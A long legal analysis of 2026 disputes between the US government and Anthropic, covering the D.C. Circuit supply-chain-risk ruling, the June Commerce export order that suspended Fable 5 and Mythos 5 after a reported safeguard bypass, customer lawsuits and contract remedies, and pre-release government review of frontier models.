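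This is the weakest part of the ruling. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a need for speed, although it might reasonably have wanted to stop new installations at once. Anthropic could object afterwards by seeking reconsideration, but it did not receive a decision until early June. If officials can skip a hearing because they are already firmly committed to a decision, the rule excuses those who most need to listen. In *Hesai*, five weeks earlier, the same court had refused to presume that an opportunity to respond would have made no difference.

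Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it takes its meaning from the words around it. Otherwise the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith. The *National Law Review* gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying.

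The text gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute had "adversary", and extracting data isn't malicious by definition. But everyone who makes software arranges and controls what it does, so the majority's definition does little to separate risky suppliers from ordinary ones. That leaves the requirement of a national security risk, and courts will rarely second-guess officials on that.

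### Why the results differ

The wording of the statutes explains much of the split. The majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, and held only that section 4713 doesn't require one. A future department could avoid the California ruling by relying on section 4713 alone.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The majority found no link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion, because the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. In April the same panel had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the determination, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin interpreted the same sequence of events as punishment for speaking out.

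The D.C. Circuit and Lin reached different conclusions partly because they were judging different acts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) asked the D.C. Circuit to review the section 4713 notice, which kept Claude out of the department's own supply chain. A contract dispute is a plausible reason for a buyer to do that. It is a much less plausible reason for the orders Lin reviewed, which told every military contractor to cut all commercial ties with the company and barred Claude from agencies with no role in defence. Even so, Hegseth announced the designation and the boycott in the same post, so the D.C. Circuit majority had to treat some language that Lin thought decisive as incidental.

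### Where the cases stand

Both rulings are in force. The California injunction protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation and the February announcements, while the department can keep Claude out of its contracts under section 4713. Contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But the rule covers anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether that includes tools such as payroll software built on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether, which would bring back part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

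On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and conflicts with the court's own due process decisions. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

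Two days later the full court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, but the conflict with *Hesai* is a good reason to grant one. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but Claude would remain excluded under section 4713 because no court has suspended that exclusion.

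### A buyer is not a licensor

In both cases the government was a customer. Lin and the D.C. Circuit agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch to another. If an office refused a model a licence, the developer would lose the whole market for that model, not just one customer.

This difference ought to help a developer's free-speech claim. The leeway that officials have with their own contractors does not apply when they regulate, so a licensing office that punished a critic would face the stricter test that Lin applied. The fair-procedure claim is less clear. Anthropic and Hesai lost the right to compete for government work, and an applicant for a first licence would have to persuade a court that a public finding of danger, combined with a ban on sales, is a comparable loss. The comparison seems good, but no court has ruled on it.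 If the D.C. Circuit's approach to harmless error survives, an office that skipped a required hearing could also argue that it would have refused the licence anyway.

Neither court decided whether training a model to refuse certain tasks is itself protected speech. Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it also remains open whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits.

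A company fighting an export order, such as the one Anthropic received in June, could not rely on the statutory half of Lin's ruling, because Congress has removed APA review of those orders. It could still bring the constitutional claims, retaliation and denial of due process, but it would need evidence as good as Anthropic had in California, where officials had published their own motives.

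## The export order that shut down two models (June 2026)

Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department instead of using those constitutional claims against the June order, and the department withdrew the order after 18 days. The deal did not settle whether export law lets officials decide who may use a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

### June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are versions of one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models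 being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Amazon researchers then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

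Press accounts put the freeze at anything from two to three weeks, and S&P Global (2026) described the order as only partially reversed. Lutnick's letters and Anthropic's announcements settle the sequence:

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Release | The public | A small group of partners |
| June 12 | First letter | No customers | No customers |
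| June 26 | Second letter | No customers | More than 100 US institutions, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| June 30 | Third letter ends the licence requirement | No customers | The same US institutions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Users worldwide | The same, with talks continuing about other partners |

Lutnick addressed the second letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had been meeting him. Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). The letter exempted the institutions on an attached list, and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff got the same exemption, but the order on Fable 5 stayed in place, so until June 30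 they could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

In the third letter he told Brown that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later.

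Not all of the earlier partners regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about the others, both domestic and foreign. Because the licence requirement no longer applied, those partners had no order to challenge and were waiting for the company and officials to reach an understanding.

### What Anthropic promised

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. The company published four commitments as well:

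- to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to share the fixes;
- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government;
- to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

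It is hard to know how much of this list resulted from the order, because Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years and describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

The legal status of the promises is unclear too. Lutnick wrote in the second letter that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Because there is no licence, the promises can't be licence conditions, and Anthropic would apparently break no export rule by dropping one. But Commerce could respond with another letter, and a court can't strike out a promise that a company made voluntarily.

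### One company, one letter

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has regularly used is-informed letters, which immediately bind a single company, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a wider restriction. The June letter was unusual because it named no customers and applied to all foreigners worldwide.

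Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but the application would probably have failed. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The bureau reviews applications under this section with "a presumption of denial". The applicant must also include everything it knows about military-intelligence uses of the item, a requirement that would be poorly suited to a chatbot with customers all over the world.

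Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. These are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. Lutnick referred to this risk in his letter. But he gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and he didn't explain how the risk applied to civilian users such as an accountant in Canada.

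One answer to the Canada point is that a Russian officer can open an account through a Canadian company, and a provider that can't check nationality can't reliably spot him. According to Semafor, officials had also worried that one partner with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China. A worldwide order is still a very blunt way to deal with either problem.

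The second provision was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It allows interim controls, and its example, "informing a person that a license is required for export", seems to describe the June letter exactly. But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified through a process that involves several departments and must include a period for public comment.

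Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce could fairly reply that, in an emergency, an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments, but the wording puts identification first.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Both provisions control exports, so the order was lawful only if letting a foreigner use the models counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the term in a section titled *Export*, which covers sending an item out of the country "in any manner". It also covers releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, known as deemed exports, but only of "technology" or source code. A user of Fable 5 types a question and gets back an answer, while the model stays in an American data centre.

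Under another of these definitions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Release*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects something that "reveals" it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights or source code. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because nothing has been revealed yet.

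BIS has also told cloud companies that selling the use of a computer is not an export. In a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), an official reasoned that a provider of computing power ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have needed to know in June 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to customers who run a program online without downloading it.

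These letters help Anthropic less than they seem to, because each answers one company's question and covers only the facts that company described. The 2014 letter also says that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though there is no export of software. Commerce could build a case on that statement, but Mayer Brown points out that the industry has relied on the letters for years and that BIS still has them on its website.

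The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. An American company can give a foreign engineer in Boston a compiled program without making a deemed export, even though the engineer could reverse-engineer the source code from it. It would be odd to control the same engineer's remote use of a program more tightly than giving them a copy. This argument applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

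The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in the exception for published software, which the regulations exclude from control. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5 without publishing the model itself, and gave only selected partners access to Mythos 5. The exception would fit a company that posts its weights online for anyone to download, so that company would have a better defence than Anthropic despite releasing far more.

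The last argument against Commerce rests on the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item through a network connection. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it then went to a Senate committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. However, one chamber's vote is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means.

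### The case for Commerce

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that Commerce might control: the model's weights, its answers and its use. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and an Anthropic employee who works with them directly has probably received a release. This part of the order had the strongest legal basis but was perhaps the least sensible, because it could have kept foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

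A model's answers could themselves count as "technology", which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled cyberweapon, the company might have released technology in writing. In that case the difficulties about remote use would not matter, because the user would have the technology itself.

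But this theory covers very few answers. The regulations don't control information outside the definition of technology, so an essay on Roman history can still be exported freely. Commerce had also required a licence for the models as a whole, without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify stopping every answer, it would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. The legal dispute would then become a factual one about how well the filters worked.

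Commerce could also argue that using a model is a way of copying it. In distillation, a developer sends a huge number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, which is possible but laborious, and which the regulations don't treat as a deemed export. The comparison works for an ordinary user but is less convincing for an account that sends millions of carefully chosen questions. A narrower order against that kind of use would have been easier to defend.

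*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), sets out the government's broader case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the sort of civilian product with military uses they exist to regulate. This is a reason Congress might want the government to have the power, but it doesn't show where Congress granted it.

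Commerce may have had a more suitable rule. A separate section of the regulations requires Americans to get a licence for services they know will help with certain foreign weapons programmes. BIS warned cloud providers about it in 2009, in the same letter that freed them from other export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended this control to support for foreign military intelligence. Under this control, Commerce would not have had to call access an export, but it would have needed some connection between a user and a listed intelligence service, so it could not have shut off access worldwide.

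### Why better arguments might still lose

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) doesn't cover export orders, which leaves ultra vires review, where Anthropic would have to show that the order violated a clear command from Congress. The rules on release and object code don't meet that test because they are BIS's own regulations, and the cloud letters have even less authority. If the APA had applied, Anthropic would have had a good chance of persuading a judge that ordinary use of Fable 5 was not an export.

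A challenger would therefore do better to rely on the wording of section 4817. One possible argument is that the Secretary must identify a technology before controlling it. Another rests on a sentence in the same section that has had less attention, under which the Secretary "may not control under this subsection the export of any technology" described in section 1702(b), the part of emergency law that protects "informational materials". The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats that protection as a limit that the export regulations lack, but Congress wrote it into the provision that Lutnick cited. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, argued that the models are informational materials.

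This prohibition is short and mandatory, as ultra vires review requires, but it's much less clear that it covers a model. Commerce would argue that Fable 5 is a tool that produces information on request and that Congress was thinking of books and films. The question is unsettled, and a judge who found it debatable would have to rule for the government because the violation would not be plain.

The prohibition also applies only to controls under section 4817, so Commerce could rely on section 744.22 instead. The challenger would then have to argue that a worldwide ban isn't a control on "specific exports", which again means accusing BIS of breaking its own regulation. The order would probably have survived a challenge, even though much of its legal reasoning looks doubtful.

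The government would therefore have had to show a judge very little under the statute. Under the APA, it would have faced questions close to those the four House members asked. The members wanted the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the technical tests behind it. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the letter arrived.

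Whether the government gave prior warning would also matter in a constitutional case. After *Hesai*, officials who skip advance notice need a particular reason for urgency. The government had one here, because someone had found a way past the safeguards of a model the public was already using. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. His account gives the government some evidence of notice, though it also suggests officials had time to put their concerns in writing and wait a day for an answer.

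A retaliation claim would have been harder to prove. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but Lutnick issued it, and that same month officials also asked OpenAI to hold back its new model.

### How dangerous was it?

According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the reported bypass gave access to "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety when it refused to act. Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said other public models could do the same things without a bypass, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. iTnews reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

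Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. These included its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but the government has published no tests of its own. If Anthropic is right, the order is hard to defend on the ground Lutnick gave, because Chinese military intelligence could already get the same help from a Chinese model.

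The government's worry could reasonably go beyond that one report. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public, and Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a general way past any company's safeguards eventually. An official who hears of a small weakness in the safeguards three days after a launch might fear that a larger one will follow. But that fear was just as reasonable on June 9, and it did not go away on June 30, because a new filter for one technique doesn't rule out a larger weakness.

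### The July hearing

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on July 14. His written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), dealt with fines, staffing and foreign software in cars.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, which Kessler would not confirm. According to S&P Global, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It does not say when they reached that view,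 so it may have been after the letter went out.

Kessler also said that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, doesn't have to go through other departments. This is correct under section 744.22, the military intelligence rule, which gives the power to BIS alone. It fits badly with section 4817, where the power to send a letter depends on a process that several departments must carry out together. Kessler's answer therefore leaves section 744.22 as the main legal basis for the order.

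Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that officials now make major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler told the committee that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards across government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). He also said he doubted that more regulation meant more national security.

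Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next company come forward if reviews of new models were voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declined to share its next model early would have to plan for a letter like the one Anthropic received, whether or not export law allows it.

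## What customers could do when access ended (June to July 2026)

Anthropic complied with the June order and negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 but dropped the case about two weeks later, after the order had ended and before any judge had ruled on the case.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion makes software that drafts pleadings and motions from the case documents lawyers upload, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company is in San Jose, California, and that its platform depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days when Anthropic switched it off.

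Legion LegalTech sued in the federal trial court in Washington and named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among the defendants, Business Standard reported. It did not sue Anthropic, although it said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under three statutes.

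The first was the Export Control Reform Act. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the suit disputed that using a hosted model amounts to a "release" of technology. The second was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is surprising because Lutnick's letter didn't rely on it. Legion presumably invoked it for its protection of "informational materials". The export statute incorporates that protection, and five paragraphs of the complaint discuss it.

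Legion's weakest claim was under the third statute, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because of the exemption for export controls. The exemption also threatened Legion's main request, that the judge vacate the order, because vacatur is an APA remedy. Without the APA, Legion would have needed to win on ultra vires review and then get an injunction stopping officials from enforcing the letter.

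Legion also sought a preliminary injunction, for which it had to show irreparable harm. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It said the order "sidelines its engineers" and that it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Legion probably chose the word "existential" because federal judges in Washington don't usually treat lost money as irreparable unless the loss threatens the business's survival, though some also count losses that nobody can be made to repay.

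The government had a good answer, because Anthropic had left all its other models running and Legion could go back to whatever it was using on June 8. Legion's rivals couldn't use Fable 5 either. Legion would have needed more specific evidence, such as a feature it couldn't finish or a client that left, but the passages of the complaint quoted in the press include none.

### Suing over an order to someone else

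Customers at first couldn't read the order that had cut them off. The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time, and the letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy four days later.

To sue in federal court, a claimant needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably fix. The Supreme Court said in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that standing is much harder to show when the government has regulated someone other than the claimant. But in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it ruled by seven votes to two that fuel producers could challenge federal approval of California rules that pushed carmakers towards electric cars. Although the rules didn't regulate fuel, the Court reasoned that fewer petrol cars would obviously mean lower petrol sales.

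Legion's position was similar. The government could have replied that the letter barred only foreigners and that Anthropic itself chose to cut off Americans. That reply is weak because Anthropic couldn't check nationality and faced criminal penalties for a mistake, which made a complete shutdown predictable. The reply fails entirely for Legion's Canadian developers, whom the letter barred directly. Their loss of access was therefore the company's clearest injury, although they had the fewest legal rights of their own among its employees.

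A ruling for Legion would probably have helped it, because Anthropic had said that it wanted to restore access as soon as possible. It might not have helped anyone else, because since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) a federal judge can't normally issue an injunction that goes further than the claimant needs. An injunction for Legion might only have stopped Commerce from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion. Anthropic could then have reconnected Legion, but it wouldn't have been obliged to, and it might have preferred to wait while it was in delicate talks with the same officials.

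MLex lists no constitutional claims, although those are the claims that the export exemption does not bar. A customer's due process claim would have been difficult because of *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980). The government had withdrawn a Pennsylvania nursing home's right to receive federal payments, and the residents, who would have to move, wanted a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, because the decision was about the home and affected them only indirectly. A software company losing access to a model has less at stake than residents losing their home, so it seems unlikely to get a hearing either. A claim that the order interfered with the customer's own right to receive information looks more promising, though it depends on a court accepting that a model's answers are protected.

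### Foreign staff and users abroad

Legion's Canadian developers could not have relied on the US Constitution themselves. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020, in a case about foreign partners of American aid groups, that foreigners outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. The developers could still have argued that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers, since ultra vires review is open to non-citizens. The Chinese textile company Changji Esquel received a full hearing on that argument but lost.

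A foreign engineer working in the United States is in a better position, because the Constitution's guarantees of free speech and due process generally cover people who live there lawfully, whatever their nationality. However, courts give the federal government leeway to treat citizens and foreigners differently, especially when it gives a security reason.

The order also exposed customers to conflicting legal risks as employers. After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). But US law also limits discrimination by citizenship and national origin. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint that its export compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.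 The law makes an exception for discrimination that another law requires, but the June letter bound Anthropic, not its customers, so a customer that moved its foreign staff off a project as a precaution might not have qualified for it.

The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access. It was evaluating the models when the order came and, according to Anthropic, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order was prompted by a flaw in those safeguards, but it shut out one of the teams best qualified to find more. The institute could in theory have sued in Washington, as Legion did. But a British government body is very unlikely to ask an American judge to overrule an ally's security decision, so its realistic option was diplomacy.

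### After the government withdrew the order

Commerce lifted the licence requirement seven days after Legion sued. On July 7, Sawicki (2026) reported that Legion had dropped its claims. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A claimant can normally drop a federal case on its own before the other side has answered and sue again later over the same events.

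Had Legion continued, the government would have asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot. Two exceptions might have saved it.

The first is voluntary cessation. A defendant normally can't end a case just by stopping the conduct at issue, because it could then start again. It has to show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to recur. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued over his place on the No Fly List. The government took him off the list and declared that it would not put him back on based on the information it then had. All nine justices agreed that this was not enough, because the declaration didn't rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

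Commerce gave Anthropic's customers less assurance against new restrictions than Fikre got. Its June 30 letter only ended the licence requirement, and at the July hearing Kessler made clear that BIS could still restrict models. A customer could also argue that any new letter restricting models would rest on the same disputed reading of "export".

The government would argue that it lifted the order because Anthropic had built a new filter, and that any future order would concern a different flaw and perhaps a different company. Some courts apply the exception less readily when the change had nothing to do with the lawsuit. On balance, *Fikre* seems to favour the customer, though a judge who saw the June order as a response to one report by Amazon's researchers could reasonably disagree.

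The second exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must be too short for a court to finish the case, and the same claimant must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again. The June order may not qualify, although it lasted only 18 days and the Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short. The D.C. Circuit, whose rulings bind the court that Legion chose, asks whether that kind of action is short by nature. The June order had no end date and was short because Anthropic and Commerce reached an understanding, while similar letters to chip companies can stay in force for years.

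Legion would also have needed to show that another order would probably affect it. It had a better argument than most customers because it builds on the newest models and employs foreigners abroad. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked in an interview what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. His worry was reasonable, but a judge would want evidence that a second order was likely.

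Legion also had a financial reason to stop. A small company can sometimes recover its legal fees from the government, but only if it is the "prevailing party". The Supreme Court held in 2001 that a claimant doesn't prevail merely because its opponent gives in. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), a civil rights case, it held that winning a preliminary injunction isn't enough either if the dispute ends before a final judgment. So even if Legion had won its injunction on June 29, it might still have had to pay its own lawyers.

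### What the provider owed its customers

A claim for lost money doesn't become moot when the service comes back, so customers could still have sued Anthropic in July. The obstacle was the terms they had accepted when they signed up.

Anthropic's mid-2025 commercial terms let it suspend service if it reasonably believes that providing the service to the customer is "prohibited by applicable law". They rule out liability for any loss a suspension causes. A separate clause excludes lost profits and limits all other damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Terms like these are common among model providers.

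The June letter never prohibited Anthropic from serving Americans, so a customer whose staff were all US citizens could argue that supplying it was lawful and that the suspension clause did not apply. The customer could make the same argument against the general contract-law rule that excuses a company when a government order prevents it from performing. Anthropic would answer that it could not reliably tell who was using an account. That answer is convincing for the evening of June 12, but less so two weeks later, when a law firm with ten employees could have sent in copies of their passports. Even so, Anthropic risked criminal penalties if one customer's paperwork was wrong.

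A customer who won that argument would recover very little. Suppose a customer paid Anthropic $3,000 a month for a year and lost a $400,000 contract because of the shutdown. The exclusion of lost profits probably rules out recovering the $400,000, and the cap would in any case limit the claim to $36,000. Customers who pay by usage are worse off, because they paid nothing for Fable 5 while it was off and so have nothing to reclaim. Courts can refuse to enforce such limits against deliberate wrongdoing, but obeying a government order hardly qualifies.

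Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their plans between June 9 and June 14, provided they cancelled by June 20. This was a concession, because payments to Anthropic are normally non-refundable. The cancellation deadline fell ten days before anyone knew that the order would end.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic included it in most paid plans until July 7, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance, and charged extra after that. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted that this was less than the company had first offered. Subscribers probably had no claim over the reduction, at least if the offer came with Anthropic's usual promotion terms, which let it change or end an offer at any time.

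Consumers in Europe have somewhat better rights. Under a 2019 EU directive, a consumer can get a proportionate price reduction when a digital service falls short of the contract, and the provider's terms can't take that right away. Someone who had subscribed specifically to use Fable 5 could have asked for part of a month's fee back, though that amount is rarely worth suing over.

Business customers can do more to protect themselves before the next shutdown than after it. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that standard service agreements, which promise a certain level of availability, typically don't cover suspensions ordered by a government. A large customer could negotiate for credits for such suspensions, or for the right to end a long contract early. It could also design its product to switch to another provider's model, which would have helped Legion more in June than any contract clause.

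### When the provider itself refuses

A provider sometimes cuts off a customer for its own reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

US antitrust law rarely forbids a company from cutting off access. The main precedent is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which was also brought by a customer. Curtis Trinko's New York law firm bought its phone service from AT&T, which needed Verizon's network to reach it. The firm claimed that Verizon filled its rivals' orders late or badly to discourage people from leaving Verizon. Justice Scalia wrote that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. He thought that forcing companies to share what makes them successful could discourage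 investment, and that judges are badly suited to setting the terms of sharing.

In *Trinko*, Scalia left room for cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985), though he placed that case "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability. The owner of three ski mountains in Aspen had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The refusal made sense only as a way to hurt the rival, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict in the rival's favor.

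A startup in Windsurf's position could point out that Anthropic had previously sold to it voluntarily, and presumably at a profit. But it would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was dangerously close to it, which is difficult while OpenAI and Google sell comparable models. A business user such as Legion would also face the objection of three justices in *Trinko*, who would have rejected that case simply because the plaintiff, a law firm, was a customer of the injured rival and not the rival itself.

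Nvidia is closer to a monopoly, and it has held back chips from buyers in China and Southeast Asia. But it did so because of uncertainty over export licences, and a company that gives up sales to avoid breaking the law isn't trying to eliminate a rival. American antitrust law also applies to few sales to buyers abroad.

The EU's rules are stricter on dominant companies. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against Google, which had refused to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. The Court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be unlawful even if the other company could survive without it. Model developers offer their models for others to build on, so the ruling might well cover them, but a European startup would still have to prove that the developer was dominant.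 A developer of frontier models would also certainly argue that access would endanger the platform's security, which can justify a refusal.

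## Government review before release, without a statute (June to December 2026)

In late June 2026 OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to customers that the government had vetted. Officials had asked for this without issuing a public order, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. A customer left out of that arrangement couldn't sue as Legion did, because there was no letter to challenge. Officials have had a written framework for reviewing new models since August, but they refuse to publish it.

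### What the June order provides

The reviews are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order creates a category called "covered frontier model" for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using a classified testing process. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but nothing requires them to publish the threshold for inclusion.

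Trump also gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, under which the government gets access to a new model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Politico. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. The developer and officials choose "trusted partners", who then get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

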